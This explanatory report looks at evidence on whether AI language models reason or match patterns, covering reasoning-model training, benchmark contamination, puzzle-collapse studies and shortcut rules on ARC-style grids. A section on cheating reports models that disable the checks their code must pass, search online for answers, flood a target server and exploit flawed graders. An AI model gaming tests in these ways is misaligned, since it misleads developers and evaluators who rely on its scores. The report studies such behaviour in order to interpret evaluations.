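# Evidence that AI models can reason, produce new knowledge and cheat on tests

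## What reasoning, new knowledge and cheating mean here

A language model is a computer program that developers train to predict text, and then usually to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all use language models. In 2022 these models still made mistakes on simple problems in logic and arithmetic, but in May 2026 an OpenAI model solved a famous open problem in mathematics. Researchers agree that the answers have improved but disagree about how the models produce them. Some say the models reason. Others think they match patterns, and get an answer right because the training data contained something similar. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay from mid-2026, traces the dispute back to the summer of 2025, when models failed surprisingly simple puzzles but also reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.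 Models also sometimes get high scores by cheating, which makes test results harder to interpret.

### From predicting text to writing out steps

Training starts with a large amount of text. For each passage, the model gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability. An algorithm compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it, to make that token slightly more probable. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given and can, for example, write the second half of a recipe from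 the first.

Training at this stage does not reward truth as such, but the training goal does not determine how the finished program works. A program that could add would predict the next line of an arithmetic book better than one that had only memorized the sums in its training data. Training a model to predict well therefore sometimes favors learning a procedure, and only testing can show whether a given model has learned one.

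In 2022 researchers found that models answer better if the prompt asks them to write out steps first. From 2024, beginning with OpenAI's o1, developers trained models to do this by default. A model trained this way is called a reasoning model, and the text it writes before its answer is called its chain of thought. The training uses reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

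The Chinese company DeepSeek described its version in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Its researchers gave a base model questions in mathematics, coding and logic that a simple program could mark. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. The program compared the final number with the known answer, or ran the model's code against test cases, and rewarded correct results. The model also earned a reward for putting its steps and answer in the right places in its output, but no reward depended on the content of the steps.

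The algorithm then scored each attempt relative to the group of 16 by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose that, ignoring any reward for format, 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1, while the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt scores roughly +1.7 and each wrong one −0.6. The algorithm then makes the correct attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, their rewards are equal, so the model learns nothing from them.

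Over about 10,000 rounds of this, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its chains of thought grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at other methods, often after the word "wait", though no one had given it examples of this at this stage. They also mixed English and Chinese, and DeepSeek trained the model it finally released to write more readably. All major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning to improve their reasoning, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*.

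The DeepSeek researchers interpreted the result as a model developing its own reasoning strategies. The evidence is consistent with that interpretation but does not prove it, because rewarding correct answers reinforces a shortcut as much as a valid procedure if both score equally well. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, suspects that the models perform "approximate retrieval" from their training data and that the written steps help with the retrieval.

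### Benchmarks, agents and contamination

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. They use the score to estimate how a model would do on similar questions outside the set. Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that it is usually a poor estimate. One reason is contamination, which means that a test's questions or answers were in the model's training data or that the model could access them during the test. Developers gather training text from across the internet, and public benchmarks soon become part of that text.

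Contamination can raise a model's score even if the model hasn't memorised any answers. A model that has seen many problems from one benchmark can learn their format and the patterns in how they are written, and so gain points without getting better at the subject. Fodor cites a science benchmark, SciEval, that generates fresh versions of its questions. GPT-4, a model from 2023, scored 65% on the fixed physics questions and 26% on the fresh ones. This result is little guide to how well current models perform, but it gives an idea of how much a familiar test can inflate scores. Outsiders can seldom check for contamination directly, since developers tend to keep their training data confidential. Keeping a test secret doesn't solve every problem either. Many mathematics benchmarks mark only the final number, so a model can get credit for reaching it by luck or by a shortcut.

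Many newer tests involve agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a command line, inside software that feeds the result of each action back to them. Researchers often rate agents by time horizon. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Contamination can also happen during the test, because an agent with a browser may find answers that were not in its training data.

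### Two ends of a scale

General reasoning means reliably applying a valid procedure to problems unlike those seen in training. Pattern matching means answering a problem based on its resemblance to training examples, without a procedure that would work on problems unlike them.

For example, a prompt might define a new sign, ⊕, as "add the two numbers, then add one" and ask for 4 ⊕ 5. A model that applies the new rule should answer 10, while one that only recalls sums will answer 9, because 4 and 5 nearly always went with 9 in its training data. But answering 10 does not prove much, since a model that doubled the second number would also give 10. Asking for 3 ⊕ 8 would distinguish the two rules, because the stated rule gives 12 and doubling gives 16.

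Ye, Jia and Ren (2025), in *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, ran an experiment very close to this one. They showed six fairly small models sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and then posed a new sum without explaining the rule. They kept the correct answer out of the examples, so the models could not find it by copying. All six models learned the rule to some degree, and did better with more examples. The two best were nearly perfect after eight examples.

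The researchers then traced the extra one in the answers of one model, Gemma-2, to a few attention heads, components that carry information from one part of the text to another. With 16 examples in the prompt, the intact model got 86% of the altered sums right. When the researchers replaced the output of six heads with what those heads produce during ordinary addition, that figure fell to zero and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. So the model was working out the usual sum and then changing it. Each head contributed part of the change: one raised the score of the next number up, another lowered the score of the number itself, and another raised the scores of all larger digits. Ye and colleagues found the same mechanism in other tasks, including addition in base 8.

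This mechanism works like a rule, and it works on sums that were probably rare or absent in this form in the model's training data. But its structure resembles a known circuit that copies repeated text, and with only four examples the model was right only a third of the time. It therefore makes more sense to treat general reasoning and pattern matching as two ends of a scale, and a model can be at different points on that scale for different tasks.

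The scale does not measure whether a model is conscious or thinks as people do. A pocket calculator applies a valid procedure very reliably, but no one thinks it is conscious. In the 1990s, a computer using brute-force search beat the world chess champion without playing the way a person does. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that we want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever we call it.

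### The "stochastic parrot"

The best-known statement of the pattern-matching view comes from Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance), a paper mainly about the costs and biases of ever larger models. They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine and "without any reference to meaning". They argued that training text contains only words, not the things the words refer to or the intentions of the people who wrote them, and that readers who find the output coherent are supplying the meaning themselves. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said more simply in a Tech Brew interview, *Inside a Hot-Button Research Paper* (2021), that the technology is at base about recognizing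 patterns, which come from the training data.

The phrase combines two claims, and one could be true without the other. The first is that the models have no access to meaning and no intention to communicate. The second is about how they put text together. Only the second bears on test results, since a program could understand nothing and still apply a procedure correctly. The paper also dealt with models such as BERT and GPT-3, which came before reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

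Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025), in *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, think that altered sums are enough to refute the parrot view. The most likely token after "8 + 3 =" in ordinary text is surely 11, but a model that has just seen two sums with one added to each answer will answer 12. This works against a crude version of the view, in which a model repeats whatever most often follows the last few words. It works less well against a version in which the model gives the most likely continuation of the whole prompt. After those examples, the most likely continuation is 12, although the model needs a rule to find it.

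Their position lies in between. They hold that models extrapolate from training data, with the prompt directing them to the relevant part, and that this falls well short of advanced human reasoning. Before crediting a model with more, they would want to rule out both memory and simple comparison with examples in the prompt. This demanding standard is useful to keep in mind for the mathematical results of 2026, which came after they wrote.

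### What each account predicts

The two accounts lead to different predictions on at least four points, so the dispute is about more than words.

| What to look at | If models reason generally | If models match patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording and greater length | Accuracy holds up, apart from occasional slips | Accuracy falls as problems look less like the training data |
| The rule behind right answers | It is the intended rule, so it works on fresh cases too | It is often a shortcut that happens to fit |
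| Results that no source contains | They appear, and they are correct | Models return known results or close variants |
| Tasks with no answer key | Much of the skill carries over | Skill stays near the tasks that training rewarded |

None of these is decisive alone. Length is the hardest to interpret. Suppose a model follows the right procedure but makes a mistake on 1% of steps and never corrects its mistakes. It will finish a 10-step problem correctly about 90% of the time and a 100-step problem only 37% of the time. Falling accuracy on long problems is therefore expected under both accounts. The useful evidence is whether accuracy drops faster than such mistakes would explain, or whether the model fails a short problem as soon as someone changes the names in it.

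New knowledge means a correct result that no earlier source contains. Establishing this requires checking both that the result is correct and that it is absent from the literature, and the second check is easy to skimp on. A model that finds a forgotten proof has done something helpful, but it has retrieved knowledge rather than produced it. A new result rules out simple recall of the whole answer, but the model may still have recombined known pieces or searched through so many candidates that one was bound to work, so how it reached the result also matters.

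Reinforcement learning has had its clearest successes on work that a computer can mark. A computer can run tests on code, and it can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. It can't mark a research plan or a legal strategy in this way. If a model were excellent at proofs but mediocre at plans, that would be evidence against *general* reasoning but not against mathematical reasoning, since plenty of good mathematicians plan badly.

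### Why cheating matters twice

Cheating means gaining a score in a way that the test's makers did not intend or had forbidden. A model can cheat without intending to deceive, as the UK's AI Security Institute also says of its own definition in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a write-up from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Hamin and Edelman divide cheating into two kinds. In solution contamination, a model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer, for instance by searching the internet for a walkthrough. In grader gaming, it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring. In their records, some models passed coding tests by disabling the checks that their code was supposed to satisfy.

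Grader gaming is a form of reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in a scoring rule instead of doing the task. It can happen in training as well as in a test. Training that rewards only the outcome also rewards bad ways of reaching it. DeepSeek's researchers chose not to use a neural network to grade reasoning tasks because they had found that models learned to exploit such graders during large-scale training.

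The most obvious harm of cheating is that it makes the score unreliable. If a model found the answer online, its score doesn't show whether it could have worked the answer out, and every comparison that relies on the score is unreliable too.

But some cheating is also evidence of ability. To pass a test by an unplanned route, an agent may have to work out how the scoring works, find a weakness in it and carry out several steps that nobody described. Hamin and Edelman expect that models may find new ways to cheat as they get better at solving problems. The skill involved varies widely. Typing a question into a search engine shows almost none. On one security benchmark, models that were meant to exploit a particular vulnerability instead crashed the target server by flooding it. That takes some competence, but flooding is a stock technique that people have written about online for years. Judging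 a clever cheat, like judging a clever proof, means asking whether the model worked out the method or had seen it before.

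## Familiar puzzles made longer or reworded

A general procedure should keep working when a problem gets longer or is reworded. In the best-known test of this, *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and four other Apple researchers reported that reasoning models suffered a "complete accuracy collapse" once a puzzle passed a certain size. Some critics took this as proof that the models cannot reason, while others blamed the experiment. Later work suggests that the models often had a correct method for solving the puzzles but failed while carrying out the moves, though this does not explain everything Apple found.

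### Apple's four puzzles

The Apple researchers distrusted the usual mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 AIME than on the 2024 one, although people did better on the 2025 test, which suggested that the older questions were in the models' training data. Puzzles gave the researchers more control, because they could make a puzzle larger without changing its rules and use a simulator to check every move.

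They used four:

- **Tower of Hanoi:** There are three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disc at a time, without ever putting a disc on a smaller one.
- **Checker Jumping:** Red and blue pieces stand at opposite ends of a row with one gap between them. They have to swap sides by sliding or jumping, and can't move backwards.
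- **River Crossing:** Actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- **Blocks World:** The player rearranges stacks of blocks into a given pattern, moving only the top block of a stack.

Apple's researchers mainly compared reasoning models with closely related models that answer without a long chain of thought. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its reasoning switched on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 against DeepSeek-V3. They also ran OpenAI's o3-mini at two settings and a smaller model derived from R1. They analyzed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size, did not let the models run code, and counted any attempt with an illegal move as a failure.

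On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On hard puzzles, the accuracy of both fell to zero.

Two other findings attracted as much attention as the collapse. The chains of thought grew longer as the puzzles got harder, but began to shrink near the point of collapse, most clearly in o3-mini, although the models mostly had plenty of tokens left. The researchers also put a solution algorithm in the prompt for two of the puzzles, so in principle the model only had to follow it. Accuracy hardly changed, and the collapse came at about the same puzzle size.

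### Small errors over a thousand moves

The Tower of Hanoi has a simple solution. To move n discs, a player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n discs need 2ⁿ − 1 moves and ten discs need 1,023.

If a model knows this method but makes mistakes at a constant rate, as in the earlier 100-step example, its chances of finishing are as follows.

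| Discs | Moves | 99% per move | 99.9% per move | 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Even at 99.9% per move, a model that knows exactly what to do fails at ten discs about two times in three.

The same arithmetic makes it less surprising that supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi didn't help. The puzzle is a standard exercise for programming students, and its solution is almost certainly in the training data. If the models could already produce the method but made mistakes carrying it out, another copy in the prompt would not help. Apple's researchers answered this objection by pointing to Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle where supplying the algorithm didn't help either. But the pseudocode they supplied for that puzzle is a search procedure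 that tries each move in turn and backs up when stuck, so a model that follows it still has to find the solution.

The timing of the mistakes is harder to explain. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs, which implies that it got about 99.9% of moves right. At that rate it should have solved eight discs about three times in four, and its first mistake in a failed ten-disc attempt should have come, on average, after move 400. But accuracy had mostly collapsed by eight discs, with the first mistake around move 40 or 50. With ten discs the first mistake came around move 100, and with twelve it sometimes came before move 50. So the error rate per move rose with the size of the puzzle, even at the start of the solution.

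Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant, independent error rate fits the data poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention heads add up as the text gets longer, and that the model writes a wrong token once the total passes a threshold. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of c steps is 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)), where r is a noise rate. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at 50 steps, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. With a constant, independent error rate, accuracy of 98% at 50 steps would fall only to about 86% at 400. A steep drop in accuracy can therefore come from noise that builds up gradually, without any change in the model's method.

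Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. For the Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the labels on the discs so that a memorized list of moves would be wrong, and gave the models an exact rule for which disc to move next. Accuracy still collapsed, roughly along the predicted curve. They conclude that accumulated error caused the collapse, not a failure of reasoning. The formula has two adjustable numbers, so its good fit supports that explanation but doesn't rule out others. It also failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths, because the formula worked once they told it to use a single method. If they are right, the model had several ways of adding but no reliable way of choosing between them, which falls short of general reasoning.

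River Crossing is harder to explain by slips alone. With three pairs the solution takes 11 moves, and Claude's first mistake typically came at move 4. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seen few examples. Pattern matching would predict early mistakes on such a puzzle. Slips also don't explain why the chains of thought shrink, because a tendency to make errors wouldn't by itself make a model write less when the puzzle gets harder.

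### Output limits and impossible crossings

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blames the models' failures on the experiment, partly because the models ran out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, the 64,000-token limit is enough for 12 or perhaps 13 discs. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed well before that, and argues instead that they chose to stop. In another user's replication, a model wrote that the pattern continued but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

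That could explain why the models wrote less on the hardest puzzles, but not why they made illegal moves near the start. If a model's only error were stopping early, the moves it did list would be correct.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail at around eight discs. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four discs on and often moving discs back and forth legally without ever finishing. Output length was therefore at most part of the problem.

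Lawsen's complaint about River Crossing was more damaging. Some of Apple's puzzles had six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple scored the models zero on them. Apple removed the unsolvable puzzles in a later version of the paper, and replied that the models had already started to collapse at three pairs, where a solution exists.

When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro got as many as 100 pairs across with a boat for four, which took up to 200 moves. It also had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two. It did worst with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. The early failure Apple saw was thus a weakness of particular models. Gemini's difficulty with a crossing depended mainly on how few sequences of moves worked, and much less on how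 long they were. People would probably find the same crossings hard.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always got it right, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a firm figure. This is good evidence that the models knew the method, but not that they worked it out, because the program appears in many textbooks and a system that only retrieves text could also return it.

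*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM that welcomes Apple's result, grants that many people also make mistakes with eight discs. It argues that people invented computers to do long, tedious calculations without mistakes, so a program that makes them is a disappointment. That seems a fair complaint about usefulness, but a person who loses track at move 90 still understands the puzzle.

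### A million moves, one at a time

If the trouble is carrying out a long sequence of moves, checking every move should help. In November 2025, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake (*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*). They used gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small model without reasoning training.

Their software made separate calls to the model for every move. Each prompt contained a strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the position after it. The software threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because the researchers had found that such answers often came with confused reasoning. It collected the remaining answers until one had appeared three more times than any other.

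In the worst case, all the wrong answers agree. If each answer is right with probability p, the right answer then wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)³). At 99.9% per answer, which is about what the researchers saw for short answers, the vote goes wrong roughly once in a billion moves. The chance of getting all million moves right is then about 99.9%. Without voting, it is practically zero.

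The experiment did not test planning, because the researchers supplied the strategy and the software tracked the position. But it helps explain the early mistakes in Apple's test. When each call dealt with one move, the error rate stayed about the same however many discs there were. In Apple's test, where a model had to write out the entire solution, errors became more frequent as the puzzle grew. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the long text caused the errors and that the individual moves were easy.

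However, voting only removes errors that vary from one attempt to the next. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the best strategy for Checker Jumping and asked for one move at a time. Most moves had an error rate near zero. But at a few positions, o4-mini was wrong more than half the time once there were 12 or more pieces on each side, and GPT-5.2 had the same problem at 15. Taking more votes at these positions only confirmed the wrong move. The difficult positions mostly differed between models, so they were probably not difficult in themselves.

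This is better evidence against a general procedure than the original collapse, because a program that applies a rule does not reliably get it wrong at particular board positions. However, both OpenAI models ran at a low reasoning setting, and some of the errors could be corrected. When Pushkin and Abbé had the models write eight moves ahead instead of one, accuracy improved on the hardest moves, apparently because a wrong move sometimes led to a contradiction that the model could detect. Combining such forecasts allowed o4-mini to solve puzzles with 13 pieces on each side, while voting on single moves failed beyond 12.

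### Tests on newer models

Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete. Models from GPT-5.5 on, he said, "do not suffer from this issue". The essay gives no test results to support this. Kambhampati, the computer scientist who thinks that models mostly retrieve, believes Apple found an "inference horizon", a limit on how many steps a model can follow given its training, and that newer models can follow more steps but haven't learned the underlying algorithms.

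*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with nine puzzles, including Sudoku and Rubik's Cube. The six models tested included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, which are newer than the models Apple tested but older than GPT-5.5. Accuracy was again high on small puzzles and dropped suddenly on large ones, often by more than 50%. Longer chains of thought did not reliably help, and gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

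They argue that real reasoning would decline gradually, so a sudden drop points to pattern matching. But they also note that if each move has a fixed probability of being right, success on the Tower of Hanoi falls sharply as discs are added, because each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. This weakens their argument. The lack of transfer between puzzles is stronger evidence of pattern matching, since a general skill at following rules should help with all of them.

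*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) comes closer to Bubeck's claim because it tests GPT-5.6 Sol, along with Claude Opus 4.8. It uses a different task, in which a model recovers a hidden formula one term at a time. Each term multiplies three of twelve bits (zeros and ones), and a further bit switches the term on or off. The formula gives 1 if an odd number of active terms equal 1, and 0 otherwise. The model receives the terms found so far and 32 rows of data, and must name the three bits in the next term, out of 220 possible combinations.

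This design avoids two of the objections to Apple's experiment. The answer is only three numbers long, so a model can't fail by refusing to print thousands of moves. And the researchers generate the formulas at random, so the models are very unlikely to have seen them.

With 15 terms already known, Sol got 10 out of 10 right and Opus got 6 out of 10. With 127 known, each got 3 out of 100. When the researchers let the models write and run code on problems of that size, Sol got 50 out of 50 and Opus got 49 out of 50. The models could evidently work out what to calculate, at least when they could try things on a computer, but they could not do the calculation reliably in text. Going through all 32 rows takes around 2,000 small multiplications, so accumulated slips may be enough to explain the failure.

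Success depended on running the code. In a follow-up with two smaller Qwen models, the prompt still included a program that had just worked, but the researchers did not let the model run it on the next step. Accuracy was below 1%.

Bubeck may still be right about Apple's particular puzzles, but a model released after GPT-5.5 still had the broader weakness in long, exact calculations done without tools. This matters less to someone who only wants a correct answer, because they can let the model run code, as a person would use a calculator. But it shows that the model itself does not apply a procedure reliably over long stretches.

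### Changing the words

A reworded question can be as short as the original, so a large drop in accuracy is less likely to come from small mistakes adding up.

GSM-Symbolic (2024), an earlier Apple study that shares four authors with *The Illusion of Thinking*, changed the names and numbers in school word problems. The models of the time did worse when only the numbers changed. Adding one irrelevant remark cut accuracy by up to 65%. In a problem about picking kiwis, the researchers added that five were a bit small, and some models subtracted five from the total. This looks like fairly pure pattern matching, because a number in a school problem is nearly always meant to be used.

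*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), a survey of the field, collects many other examples. In a card-sorting test that psychologists use, ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo had learned to match cards by color when the experimenters switched the rule to shape without saying so. It kept following the old rule despite feedback on its mistakes, so it got only 25.1% right. In another example, GPT-4 Turbo read a clock showing 5:45 as 9:00. Both models date from 2023, so these past failures are a poor guide to what current models get wrong.

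More recently, *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2026) tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer had been replaced with "None of the other answers". For a question about the capital of Australia, for instance, the options might be Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". A model that has learned that the capital is Canberra should still answer correctly, but one that picks the option most closely associated with the question will choose Sydney.

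Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, depending on the model. Several large and widely used models scored below chance, which is more revealing than the average drop. Random guessing would get some questions right, so a score below chance means that something drew these models towards wrong options. They may have taken a shortcut, either by matching answers to questions or by relying on a pattern learned from old exams, where "none of the above" is rarely correct. Some drop was to be expected anyway, because ruling out every option is harder than recognizing a right answer.

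Translation had much less effect than removing the expected answer. The models did about as well on professionally translated questions as on the originals, in English and Spanish, even though translation changes every word. Removing the answer also lowered scores more on a public benchmark than on a private set of exam questions, as one would expect if some of the public questions were in the training data.

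Recent models with reasoning training did best, and their accuracy fell far less than that of the others. A model's size did not reliably predict how well it did. Sánchez Salido and colleagues take these results as a sign that training methods matter more than scale. The results also make the largest drops weak evidence about current reasoning models.

Researchers at Arizona State University investigated why models struggle with unfamiliar questions. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), they trained small models from scratch on artificial tasks, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They then changed the task, the length of the problem or the format of the question. The models' chain-of-thought reasoning worked on questions similar to the training data but failed on less similar ones, and the researchers called this reasoning a "brittle mirage".

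Outsiders can't run this experiment on a commercial model, because they don't know what it was trained on. But the small model in the study was trained only on a few artificial tasks, which does little to favor a method that works beyond them. A large model trains on many kinds of problem, which may favor a general method. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can learn to write convincing steps without learning a procedure that carries over to other tasks, but much weaker evidence that the largest models have done so.

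## Grid puzzles: right answers from the wrong rule

In 2019 François Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles whose rules, unlike those of the Tower of Hanoi, the solver has to work out from examples. He called it the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) and wanted it to measure general intelligence rather than acquired knowledge. In late 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on it. Researchers at the Santa Fe Institute in New Mexico later gave o3 and two other models a simpler test of the same kind, and asked them to state the rule as well as the answer. More than a quarter of o3's right answers came with a rule that the test's designers had not intended, or that did not fit all the examples.

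### Two rules that fit the same examples

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids. In each pair, a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid. The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colors. Only an exact match counts as correct. Chollet based the puzzles on ideas he thought were close to innate in people, such as objects, counting and simple geometry, so that facts learned at school would help little.

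People see the puzzles as pictures, but models usually receive them as text, with an arbitrary digit for each color (1 for blue, 2 for red, 3 for green, 4 for yellow and so on).

Suppose a puzzle has two examples. In the first, a green square sits above a blue one, and only the blue one remains afterwards. In the second, a yellow bar sits above a red one, and only the red one remains. Most people would conclude that the rule is "delete the upper shape". But the colors are coded as numbers (blue is 1, red is 2, green is 3 and yellow is 4), so "delete the shape with the higher number" also fits both examples.

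If the new grid has yellow above blue, both rules leave the blue shape, so a solver using the wrong rule still gets full marks. If it has blue above yellow, the intended rule leaves the yellow shape and the shortcut leaves the blue one. We therefore can't tell which rule a solver used from its score on grids with yellow above blue.

### Asking models for their rule

*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) used ConceptARC, a set of puzzles covering 16 simple concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 tasks. The group includes Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who has studied abstraction in machines for decades. Her earlier paper, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023),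 reported a large gap between GPT-4 and people on the same puzzles.

The new study tested three reasoning models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Each had to return the finished grid and state its rule in plain English. The human results came from an earlier experiment, in which online participants saw the puzzles as images, drew their answers and explained them.

The researchers sorted the rules by hand into three groups: the intended rule, an unintended rule that fits the examples, and a rule that doesn't fit them. To check how subjective this was, four of them classified 192 rules independently. Pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average. The table gives the results for text puzzles, with the models at a medium reasoning setting and able to run Python code.

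| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule that fits | Rule that doesn't fit | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 21% | 6% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 20% | 8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 10% | 9% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 3% | 4% | 19% |

The last four columns break down only the correct grids. About 27% of the correct answers from o3 and Gemini came with an unintended or ill-fitting rule, compared with 19% for Claude and 7% for people. Quanta Magazine quotes the group as saying the models were using "surface-level 'shortcuts'". The human figure is a little too low because many participants' explanations were too vague to classify. Excluding those answers raises it to about 9%.

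o3 was slightly more accurate than people, but it gave both a correct grid and the intended rule on only about 55% of all tasks. People did both on about 67%, if their unclassified explanations were as good as the classified ones.

Some of the shortcuts look very different from anything a person would try. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the color in the middle of a row. Claude took the colors that appeared least often, sorted them by number and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct. Another puzzle asked, in effect, which of several overlapping shapes was at the bottom. Claude chose the color that filled the smallest share of the box around it. That often works because the shapes on top hide parts of the bottom one, but it would fail if the bottom shape were solid and mostly uncovered.

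People's rules more often mentioned objects, such as shapes, lines and squares, while the models' rules more often mentioned cells, rows and values. This difference may help explain why o3 did better than people on puzzles about counting (80% right, against 61%) but worse on puzzles that required removing stray cells from a picture (47%, against 89%). To remove stray cells, a solver first has to see which cells belong to an object.

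### When the puzzles were pictures

Accuracy fell sharply when the models received the puzzles as images. With Python, o3 dropped from 76% to 29%, Claude from 55% to 7% and Gemini from 60% to 6%. Without Python, o3 scored 6%. People had also worked from images, and they were far more accurate than the models given the same format.

But the models were better at stating rules than at producing grids. On the image puzzles, o3 stated the intended rule 40% of the time, Claude 14% and Gemini 24%. Gemini found the right rule about four times as often as it produced the right grid. Many of the mistakes were visual, such as misjudging the size of a grid, putting a shape slightly out of place or confusing one color's digit with another's. The researchers found visual errors in about half of o3's answers and three quarters of Gemini's. Python helped o3 because it let the model measure the grid with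 image-processing software.

On the picture tasks, accuracy understates the models' ability to abstract. They may still have reasoned less well with pictures than with text, since o3 stated the intended rule on 57% of the text tasks and a smaller share of the picture tasks. But misreading the examples can also lead a model to infer the wrong rule, so the experiment can't fully separate errors in reading the pictures from errors in reasoning.

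### Can the stated rule be trusted?

The study treats a model's explanation as a guide to how it solved the puzzle. That could be a mistake, since a model might follow a good procedure and describe it badly. Beger and colleagues checked whether each grid matched the rule the model gave, and it did in more than 90% of cases. This shows that the explanations were usually consistent with the answers, but not that they describe what happened inside the model.

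The reported percentages allow a stronger check of whether o3 used the rules it stated. On text puzzles, its grid was right about 96% of the time when it stated the intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended rule that fit the examples. If o3 had been using the intended rule all along and merely describing it strangely, its grids should have been right nearly as often in the second case. Harder puzzles may lead to both unintended rules and wrong grids, which would explain some of the gap, but a gap this large suggests that the stated rules were usually related to the answers.

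Another objection is that the comparison with people is unfair because the models received digits, and the order of digits is a real pattern in the examples. People might use it too if they worked from rows of numbers, but the study didn't test this. However, the digits don't seem to explain most of the shortcuts. Among the models' rules that fit the examples, about 30% were unintended when the models received text and 27% when they received images. This isn't a perfect test, because the models still had to write their answers in digits when they saw images.

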